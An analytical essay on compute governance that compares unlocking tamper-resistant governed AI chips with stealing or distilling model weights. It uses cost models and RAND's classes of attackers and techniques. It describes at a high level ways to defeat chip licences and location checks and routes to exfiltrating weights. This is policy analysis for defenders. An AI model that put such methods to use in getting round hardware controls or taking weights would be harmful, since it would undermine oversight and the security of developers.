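# Weight theft and distillation as substitutes for acquiring ungoverned compute

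## Governed chips, and why an attacker may want a model instead of compute

Governed chips are AI chips with a built-in mechanism that limits or reports how their owners use them. They are part of compute governance, a branch of AI policy that tries to influence what people do with AI by controlling computing power, or compute. Governments already restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to some countries. These export rules become much less effective once a chip has crossed the border, whereas a built-in mechanism would keep working.

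*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for starting with hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but chips are physical objects, so one party can have them while another doesn't. A few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, also dominate the supply.

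The owner of a governed chip may want to break the mechanism that governs it. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to defeat that mechanism by physical or digital attack. Increasing it takes money and design time, and can make chips harder to cool and repair. How much is worthwhile depends partly on the attacker's alternatives. Someone who wants a capable AI model may be able to steal one (weight theft) or train an imitation on another model's answers (distillation) without attacking the chip's defences.

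### A licence that runs out

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module could disable the chip if it lacked a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator.

O'Gara and colleagues describe what such a scheme needs. The licence is a digital file that permits a fixed amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and when the permitted amount runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner gets a new licence. The issuer signs each licence with a secret key to prevent forgery, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored in memory that the owner cannot alter. A serial number prevents the owner from using an old licence twice, and a device number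 ties each licence to one chip. Intel already sells something similar for commercial reasons. Its On Demand product requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain features of a chip they own.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a much more detailed circuit design. Instead of a single module, it spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a basic operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. To renew its permission, a block generates a random number (a nonce), which the chip's owner passes to the authorising body. That body signs a licence valid only for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its "usage allowance". Each authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the operation the block controls stops working correctly, so the chip's calculations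 go wrong.

The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip powers on. Withholding a new allowance is therefore enough to disable the chip, which is useful because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The hardware is small. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

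An attacker who successfully tampered with a chip could run it indefinitely without permission. Petrie's design makes this laborious. The attacker could edit circuits with a focused ion beam or disturb them with voltage glitches, but would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working logic next to them, and repeat the work on each chip. Reading out the public key would not help, because it is not secret. The authorising body's secret key is a better target, because whoever steals it can issue valid licences without limit. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can use the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

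The main adversary Petrie considers is a covert, non-state project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise, which the design aims to stop from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The "ambitious" case is a government that has the chips and attacks them openly. These claims are about a design on paper, and nobody has yet shown that a finished chip of this kind would withstand either adversary.

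### A check on where the chip is

A location check requires less of the chip. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, servers at known places ("landmarks") send the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge is sent cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area down. Real signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and follow indirect routes, so a tighter estimate must rely on how long internet traffic usually takes.

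An attacker has some ways to exploit that reliance. A private fibre line can carry replies faster than the ordinary internet and make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. Delaying the replies works less well, because a regulator can treat any chip it cannot locate as suspect. The most damaging attack is to extract the chip's secret key and load it onto another device in a permitted country. That device then answers the challenges while the real chip runs somewhere else.

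A chip whose location check only reports where it is computes just as well in a forbidden country as in a permitted one, so tampering with the check only hides the chip's location from the authorities. Faking the location gains the attacker compute only if the chip's permission to run depends on where it is, for instance if a chip in the wrong country can't renew its licence.

### What is in place in late 2026

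The two designs are at different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated the feasibility of 20 proposed mechanisms. It rated location checks that use software and signal delay as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. It rated off-switches built into the hardware as still needing research and development, a grade for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could build adequately secure mechanisms in 18 months to four years. It also warned that commercial versions of the underlying technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

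Location checking is already in limited use. Nvidia introduced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says it will require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where they are.

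In the United States, the Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking, but it is not law as of early December 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Congress has yet to release the final text or vote on it.

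Even if it passes, the Act may not produce many governed chips. The version a House committee approved in March by 42 votes to 0 required neither location-tracking technology nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version's definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), includes periodic on-site audits, so a company could in principle comply by letting inspectors count its chips. The committee text also gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

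The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March that the Act's tracking requirements were untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, though Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Act would only help the authorities locate a diverted chip, not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. The renewable licence, the design that would give an attacker a reason to unlock chips, is therefore still only a proposal.

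### From chips to answers

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips run huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs improve. Whoever holds the finished weights can run and alter the model, so an attacker might seek the weights instead of the chips needed to train them.

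Researchers measure the compute used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a format common in training. Assuming that a large training run achieves 40 per cent of this, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about a month. Training frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can do, takes more FLOP than that. O'Gara and colleagues wrote that frontier developers typically use over 100,000 H100s, and that the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

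Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A single answer needs a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, although the total becomes large when millions of people ask questions. Most customers of frontier models never hold the weights. Their software queries the model on the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface) and receives only the answers.

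Chips, then, produce weights, and weights running on chips produce answers. An attacker can break in at any of these points:

- **Chips.** The attacker unlocks governed chips and has raw compute, but must still find the data and the expertise to train a model, or get hold of a finished one.
- **Weights.** The attacker copies the file from the developer and skips the training bill altogether. How hard this is depends on the developer's security, which the research institute RAND grades from SL1 to SL5.
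- **Outputs.** The attacker collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, as American developers accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing. This saves part of the work of training and leaves the rest.

Weights and outputs, like data and algorithms, are hard to govern because they are information and very easy to copy. Chip controls cover only the physical part of the process. Once a developer has used 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the result is a file, and a thief who takes it does not need to repeat the computation.

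The licence described above would not necessarily stop the thief from running the stolen model either. A meter that counts clock cycles measures how much a chip computes but cannot detect whose model it is running. Someone with a modest number of legally bought, licensed chips could therefore run stolen weights on them without tampering. A more ambitious mechanism might check which model a chip is running, but Ansari cites an assessment that verification this detailed is not currently possible without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

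Legal compute thresholds have a similar gap. Ansari lists distillation among the ways around them, because it transfers abilities from a larger model to one whose own training may stay under the limit.

Some chip defences can also make weight theft harder. O'Gara and colleagues discuss encrypting the traffic between chips as a way to limit how many an owner can link together. The same encryption would keep an attacker who taps those connections from reading the weights.

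### What the attacker wants it for

Whether a stolen or imitated model can replace unlocked chips depends on the attacker's purpose.

A criminal group may want one capable model to help it plan cyberattacks or develop a weapon. It doesn't need 10,000 chips if it can get a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them, and a good imitation of the model might also be enough. The group could therefore steal a model instead of unlocking governed chips and training one from scratch. If theft is cheaper, making the chips harder to unlock does not raise the group's costs, so more tamper resistance is useful only until unlocking and training cost as much as theft.

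But stolen weights don't replace compute for an attacker who wants to run a model at large scale, such as a government that plans to monitor the messages of a whole population, or a company with millions of users. Each answer uses compute, and ten times as many answers need roughly ten times as much. If anything, stolen weights make unlocked chips more valuable, because the attacker now has a better model to run on them. Tampering is also only one way to get compute. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes chips diverted to China after legal sale abroad and Chinese firms renting capacity in overseas data centres, and China is developing advanced chips of its own.

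An attacker who wants to train a new frontier model could save some compute by starting from stolen weights or by training on another model's answers. But if training runs keep growing at anything like the pace of the past decade, a copy of today's best model will soon fall behind, and an attacker who wants to match or overtake the leading developers will need a large cluster of working chips, however much it has stolen.

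## How a cheaper route limits the useful strength of tamper resistance

An attacker who wants one capable model can estimate the cost of each way to get it and choose the cheapest. The comparison below, between unlocking governed chips and stealing weights, uses a few simple assumptions and invented prices. It does not come from the literature on governed chips.

Suppose the attacker already holds n governed chips and has to unlock all of them. Developing the attack costs F once, for laboratory equipment, specialists' salaries and chips ruined in practice. Each chip then costs a further m to unlock. The break cost is

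F + m·n

Petrie's off-switch is supposed to prevent misuse at the scale of n = 10,000. If F is $50 million and m is $2,000, the attacker pays $50 million + (10,000 × $2,000) = $70 million at that scale.

A thief faces a different bill. Each attempt to steal the weights costs A and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent and the thief can keep trying, success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the weights cost A/p. The thief also needs r residual chips to run or adapt the model, at a price e each from a source that doesn't involve breaking governed chips. The total is

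A/p + e·r

If A is $15 million and p is 0.5, the weights cost $30 million on average. Five hundred residual chips at $40,000 each add $20 million, for a total of $50 million. The theft figures are illustrative. The same calculation applies to distillation if A is the cost of collecting a model's answers, p is the chance of getting enough of them to train a good student, and r is the number of chips needed for training and later use.

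This attacker will steal, because theft is $20 million cheaper. Tamper resistance is therefore useful against it only up to a break cost of $50 million. If the chip designer doubled m to $4,000, the break cost would rise to $90 million, but the attacker would still pay $50 million. The last $20 million of the existing resistance also adds nothing to this attacker's costs. If the chips were weaker, with F at only $10 million, tampering would cost $30 million, and every extra dollar of resistance would cost the attacker a dollar until the break cost reached $50 million.

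Even below the ceiling, more tamper resistance may not be worth buying, because the designer has to protect every chip it sells and the attacker only has to break some of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that countries which distrust each other could duplicate the security components on a chip, and that an increase in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent would not necessarily rule this out. The extra 5 per cent is $2,000 on a $40,000 chip, or $2 billion over a million chips. That would be a lot to spend to raise one attacker's cost of breaking the protection from $50 million to $70 million.

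The formula also slightly understates the cost of tampering, because an attacker who unlocks the chips must still train a model. If training costs $30 million in electricity, data and staff, the tampering route costs $100 million in total, and the ceiling on the break cost alone drops to $20 million. An attacker who first had to buy the 10,000 chips, at around $40,000 each, would prefer theft even if the chips had no tamper resistance.

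Better security at the AI developer has the opposite effect, making it worthwhile to protect chips more strongly. If it cuts p from 0.5 to 0.25, the weights cost $60 million and the whole theft route costs $80 million. Tampering at $70 million is then cheaper, and strengthening the chips is useful again until breaking them costs $80 million.

Writers on governed chips come close to this reasoning but don't complete it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) would ideally make tampering technically infeasible, but its easier goal is to make it "so costly, per-device, that it is not worthwhile". Whether tampering is worthwhile depends on what else the attacker could do with the money, which the useful ceiling quantifies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a similarly modest aim for controls in firmware, the low-level software that runs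 a chip. They are meant to make unauthorised use harder and more expensive over time, not to be perfectly secure.

O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-resistant" if it puts tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, and "tamper-proof" if it puts tampering beyond the budgets and abilities of all of them. A limited budget can prevent an attacker from tampering, which the existence of a cheaper alternative cannot do. For example, an attacker with $40 million cannot pay $70 million to unlock the chips, and cannot count on being able to afford a theft that costs $50 million on average. But they can afford one theft attempt and then 500 chips, for a total of $35 million, with an even chance of getting what they want.

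### When the residual chips are locked too

So far the thief has been able to find 500 chips without breaking any governed ones. Suppose instead that it can get only governed chips and has no licences for them. To unlock the 500 it needs, it has to develop the same attack as the tamperer. It pays $30 million for the weights, $50 million to develop the attack (F) and $1 million to unlock 500 chips at $2,000 each, for a total of $81 million. Tampering with all 10,000 chips costs $70 million, so the attacker does that instead of stealing the weights.

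In general, theft is now the cheaper route only if

A/p + F + m·r < F + m·n

F appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

A/p < m·(n − r)

In the example, the left side is $30 million and the right side is $2,000 × 9,500 = $19 million. Raising F to $500 million would change neither, so the attacker would still tamper but would pay $450 million more. Theft therefore puts no ceiling on F, because the thief can't avoid paying it.

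The effect on m is less clear-cut. The two routes cost the same when m is about $3,160. Below that, the attacker unlocks 10,000 chips, so each extra dollar of m adds $10,000 to its costs. Above that, the attacker steals the weights and unlocks only 500 chips, so each extra dollar still adds $500, a twentieth as much.

So theft limits the useful strength of tamper resistance only where the attacker can get residual compute without breaking the same chips. For now attackers generally can, since the off-switch is still a proposal. Even if manufacturers adopted it soon, the hardware would typically take years to design and make, and the new AI chips would take even longer to replace the old ones, as Petrie points out. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without any such mechanism keeps growing in the meantime.

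Some ungoverned compute would probably remain available even under a mature system. Aarne and Petrie imagine an international body that keeps a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for violations. They still expect that malicious actors could get small amounts of unregistered compute, and think the rules could probably exempt consumer graphics chips. They find this tolerable because small amounts would probably not stop the system from governing the most powerful models. This argument is persuasive about training such a model from scratch, but much less so about an attacker who has stolen a finished one and needs only enough chips to run it, however many that is. Such an attacker might also run the model on properly licensed chips.

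Regulators could raise the ceiling by restricting this outside supply. If the other figures stay the same, theft remains cheaper than tampering until residual chips cost $80,000 each.

Chips can also protect the weights directly. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a secure processor that encrypts all data leaving the enclosure. A developer could then encrypt a model so that only particular governed chips can decrypt and run it. A thief who copied the encrypted file would also have to break into one of those chips or get the keys some other way. If the same attack works on those chips and on the attacker's own, the cost of theft again includes F, even when the residual chips come from elsewhere. Theft then costs a little over $100 million, and F cancels as before.

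This thief needs to open only one chip to leak the weights, though, so m barely matters. Petrie and colleagues similarly distinguish threats against which a high extraction cost per device is enough protection from those against which the design should ideally prevent even a single leak. A designer whose chips guard weights in this way would be wrong to stop at $50 million, because stronger resistance would make the theft still more expensive.

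### One-off costs and costs per chip

Because F and m behave so differently, it matters which of them a defence raises. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licence scheme that existing chips might receive through a firmware update. He gives priority to stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. Exploiting a firmware flaw is one such attack. Finding the flaw may be expensive, but reusing it costs almost nothing, and any chip that never updates past the flawed version stays vulnerable indefinitely. F is therefore nearly the whole cost, and m is close to zero. Stealing the regulator's signing key would have the same effect.

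Physical attacks have a larger m. They may require expensive equipment, and Petrie expects them to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. His later off-switch, with its thousands of separate blocks, would raise m further.

Packaging also affects the break cost. An enclosure around several chips is probably quicker to design than one fitted tightly to each, but Petrie and colleagues note that the attacker then gets several chips for every enclosure it defeats. Suppose opening an enclosure costs $16,000 and it holds eight chips. Then m is $2,000, as in the example. If each chip had its own enclosure of the same strength, m would be $16,000 and the break cost would rise from $70 million to $210 million.

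An attacker can also need to break far fewer chips than they want to use. O'Gara and colleagues warn that where a mechanism limits how many chips an owner can link together, an attacker might compromise a few chips and use them as bridges to pass training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate. With 100 bridges, the break cost in the example would be $50.2 million, almost all of it F. Doubling m would add only $200,000.

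Nobody has good figures for either cost. Petrie and colleagues read the public literature as showing that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but say it is unclear whether states can defeat them, or how much it would cost to defeat each additional device. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. It also treats adapting tamper-proof enclosures to AI chips as an unsolved problem, because heat and very fast data connections have to pass through the enclosure.

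The costs are also unlikely to stay the same. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the electron microscopes and focused ion beams that attackers use are becoming cheaper. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter by the security researcher Ross Anderson, describes amateurs renting equipment that only well-funded organisations once had. An attacker may also avoid paying F if somebody else has already paid it and shares the method. Anderson gives the example of remote car keys, where car theft rose notably after people reverse-engineered the devices.

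The same chapter describes how attackers could get around the strong hardware of the IBM 4758, a processor that banks used to protect customers' PINs. It was sealed behind metal shielding and a membrane that detected cutting. Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking it between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. But he and a colleague, Mike Bond, found flaws in the banking software that most of its users ran on it. A programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of commands that made the device leak PINs or keys, and a thicker membrane would not have prevented this. Anderson adds that many banks pay high prices for secure modules to satisfy formal requirements, then rely on other access controls to keep attackers away from them. The parallel with weight theft is loose, since the easier route here still went through the protected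 device, but in both cases stronger tamper resistance adds little when attackers have an easier route.

### Aims, guesses and deadlines

The $50 million ceiling assumes that either route gives the attacker what it wants. A government that plans to run a model on a whole population's messages wants the 10,000 chips themselves, which weight theft doesn't provide. If it has no model yet, it must get one whether it unlocks its chips or finds others, so the cost of the weights doesn't affect the choice. It can unlock its 10,000 chips for $70 million or get 10,000 ungoverned ones for $400 million. The ceiling for this government is therefore $400 million, the price of the ungoverned chips, however little weight theft costs.

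The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because a failed theft may alert the developer. Suppose the chance of success, p, is 0.5 on the first attempt and 0.1 on every later one. After a failure, continuing to attempt theft would cost another $150 million on average, plus $20 million for the residual chips. A sensible attacker would try once and tamper if that failed. This costs $60 million on average: $15 million for the attempt, half of the $20 million for residual chips, and half of the $70 million for tampering. That is still cheaper than tampering straight away, but the ceiling is no longer absolute. Between $50 million and $170 million, each extra dollar of break cost adds 50 cents to the attacker's average bill, because the attacker has to tamper half the time.

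Attackers don't know these numbers in advance. A team could spend years on F and end up where Anderson's did with the 4758, so a cautious attacker may avoid tampering even when it would be the cheaper route. The designer also has to guess, and early. CNAS estimates that adequately secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, so the ceiling could move a long way before the chips are on sale. If developers protect their weights better in the meantime, the ceiling rises, and nobody can easily add a stronger enclosure to a chip already in a customer's data centre. That is a reason to build in somewhat more resistance than today's ceiling would justify. But the ceiling could instead fall, for instance if distillation becomes easier, and the extra resistance would then be wasted.

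The choice between theft and tampering also depends on time, which may matter more than money to an attacker in a hurry. Suppose each attempted theft takes nine months, so that success takes a year and a half on average, while unlocking the chips and training a model takes a year. Theft then saves $20 million but takes six months longer. An attacker who would pay more than about $3.3 million to have the model a month sooner would do better to tamper. If theft were faster than tampering, the delay would count against tampering, and the ceiling on useful tamper resistance would be lower in dollars.

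The strength of some defences is easier to measure in time than in money. One variant of Petrie's security block uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authorising body also knows, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker who had kept them all could know about half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a new licence. If the block allows one guess a second, trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year.

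A larger budget would not make the block accept guesses faster. But the attacker could work on all its blocks in parallel, so 10,000 chips might take no longer than one, which makes the delay more like F than m.

New chip generations add another delay. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years, or that owners upgrade every two. If each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again, and an attacker who needs current hardware pays F each time. A thief who wants to keep up must also steal each new model, so both costs recur.

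Attackers also differ in how much they fear being caught. O'Gara and colleagues, using categories from the CNAS report, distinguish attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery, those who spend heavily but in secret, and those who spend heavily and don't care who knows. Seals that show tampering can deter the secretive ones, and CNAS thinks they could be enough where inspectors can occasionally visit. A seal adds the expected penalty to the break cost without making the chip any harder to open. It adds nothing for a government that breaks its chips openly. Such a government may also have a lower F if it helped design or make the chips, a possibility Petrie allows for. The same enclosure can therefore be far above the ceiling for one attacker and far below it for another.

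## How model weights are stolen and what it costs

To steal a frontier model's weights, a thief must get into the developer's systems, reach a computer that holds the weights, and move a copy out before anyone stops the transfer. The last step is harder than with most secrets because the file is so large. RAND (2024) puts the weights of a frontier model at terabytes, or trillions of bytes. A design document can be emailed in a second, but a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to transfer at one megabyte per second. A data-centre connection of ten gigabits per second could carry it in under half an hour.

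Ordinary cybersecurity makes it harder to break in. Developers can update their software promptly to fix known flaws, require a physical security key as well as a password, and check their suppliers' security. Guards and locked doors protect the data centre. These measures don't stop an employee who already has access, or an outsider who has bribed one.

Other defences keep people already inside away from the weights. A developer can store the weights in very few places, require several people to approve sensitive access, and make researchers use an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or unworkable.

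Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, which exposes them to theft. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a valuable next step, although RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

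To stop the file from leaving, a developer can monitor outgoing traffic, limit its speed, or disconnect the computers that store the weights from other networks. Some of the experts thought speed limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

Simple arithmetic partly supports both sides. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes, so two terabytes equals about 330 million such answers. A single server needs only a slow connection to send text to customers, and limiting it to that speed would delay a thief for a long time. But a very popular service might send hundreds of millions of answers in a few days, so a limit on the service's total output would do little to slow a thief.

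### Five classes of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that help an attacker reach the weights or copy them. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, which include distillation
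- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and blackmail

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these techniques against real organisations, though not necessarily against AI developers. Strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so a developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

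RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources they can commit to a single operation. The figures for each class are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
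| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have much less money and expertise than a criminal group but may already have access to what they want to steal. The two state classes have advantages beyond their budgets, such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

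The five security levels match these classes. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1, and so on up to SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4, it also recommends that developers build the most important restrictions into hardware rather than trust software alone at critical points.

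At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models. The facility would keep its systems strictly separate and use links that physically carry data in only one direction. Its operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

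Experts also estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each technique. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. These are some of the scores:

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
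| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Defeating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row is especially relevant to governed chips. The experts gave criminal groups at most a 20 per cent chance of defeating physical hardware security, and gave the most capable states only about an even chance. They considered bribery and software flaws much more promising for any attacker with serious resources. This fits the idea that theft is often the easier route.

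But the comparison is skewed in favour of theft. Most of the scores assume the victim is an average technology company at SL1, which is much easier to steal from than a careful AI developer. The hardware score assumes the hardware defence is present and covers getting through it once, whereas someone who wants 10,000 unlocked chips has to repeat the work.

RAND counts a technique as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if more steps remain, so its scores are not the chances of stealing a model. A theft that needs three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, succeeds about a third of the time. The odds improve if the attacker has several ways to complete a step. For example, two independent methods with a 50 per cent chance each give a 75 per cent chance that at least one works.

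### What the budgets say about the price

The budgets are the best public stand-in for A, the cost of one attempted theft in the earlier comparison with tampering. Against a developer at SL3, a $1 million operation will probably fail and a $10 million one has a reasonable chance of success, so A lies between the two. If each attempt costs $10 million and has even odds of success, stealing the weights costs $20 million on average. Adding the same $20 million for residual chips puts the useful ceiling on tamper resistance at $40 million, below the $50 million in the invented example.

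If the developer reached SL4, most $10 million operations would fail, and the thief might need something closer to OC5. Even an attempt at a tenth of the OC5 budget would cost $100 million, or $200 million per success if half of attempts succeeded. Tampering would be far cheaper at $70 million, so stronger chips would be worth considering again.

These figures are judgements rather than measured prices. RAND consulted experts and chose the classes as rough thresholds on a continuous scale. An operation with a budget of $10 million belongs in OC4 by definition, but RAND did not find that stealing weights costs $10 million. The feasibility scores are also judgements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and the final scores are what RAND calls a "conceptual 'center of mass'" of their opinions. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states.

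The budgets also leave out much of what an operation uses. An OC4 operation has 100 people and $100,000 per person for a year, which might barely cover the salaries of skilled specialists. The expensive tools and infrastructure already exist. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a flaw can spread that cost over many operations, though each use risks the victim discovering the flaw and getting it fixed.

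A should therefore be different for each attacker. An intelligence agency may pay $10 million for an operation that a private company could not buy for several times as much. The $1 billion covert project in Petrie's paper on off-switches is hard to classify for the same reason. It has the budget of OC5 but lacks the decades of preparation and state protection. A disgruntled engineer who can already reach the weights might need hardly any money.

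### What developers claim, and what thieves have taken

Leading American developers seem to be around the middle of the scale. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report cites two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is right, the companies can probably stop most hobbyists and ordinary professional hackers, might stop a criminal syndicate, and are unlikely to stop a determined intelligence agency.

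Anthropic's own statements are broadly consistent with this. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3. It described the security part as protecting the weights against non-state attackers, which leaves out OC4 and OC5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that gaps remain against states and sophisticated insiders.

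Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* summarises both companies' responses to the Financial Times. Anthropic accepts that it must invest more to deal with advanced state attackers, and wants government and industry to work together on this. OpenAI says that security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI. In Newsit's summary, OpenAI does not specify which attackers those layers could stop.

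The attackers these companies are least able to keep out are also the most likely to be able to break a governed chip. The experts scored only states as having much chance against hardware security. A state that only wants a capable model will probably find stealing one cheaper than breaking governed chips. A criminal group might find both too hard.

Better security at the developers would change that, but Newsit notes that stricter access controls and limits on how staff handle research data could delay new models while the companies are racing each other. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to adopt less protection than a government might want.

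As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a developer and stealing the weights of a frontier model. The closest examples are leaks. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the files seem to have come from people or companies the developer had given access to, so the leaks are little help in estimating the cost of a break-in.

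The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a government that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. Most advanced hacking groups that states run or sponsor operate for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

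### Stealing the method

An attacker can also steal the knowledge that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model architecture, a way to clean training data, or a small change that makes training more stable.

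This knowledge can save a lot of compute. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which cut it to roughly a third each year. An attacker who stole a year's worth of unpublished progress could in principle train an equally capable model with about a third of the chips.

Suppose the stolen method reduces the number of chips the attacker needs from 10,000 to about 3,300. At the prices used earlier, the cost of unlocking the chips falls only from $70 million to about $57 million, because the attacker still has to develop the attack. The cost of buying ungoverned chips falls from $400 million to about $133 million. The stolen method therefore lowers the ceiling on tamper resistance far more than it lowers the break cost. An attacker might also keep all 10,000 chips and train a better model, in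 which case its demand for compute doesn't fall.

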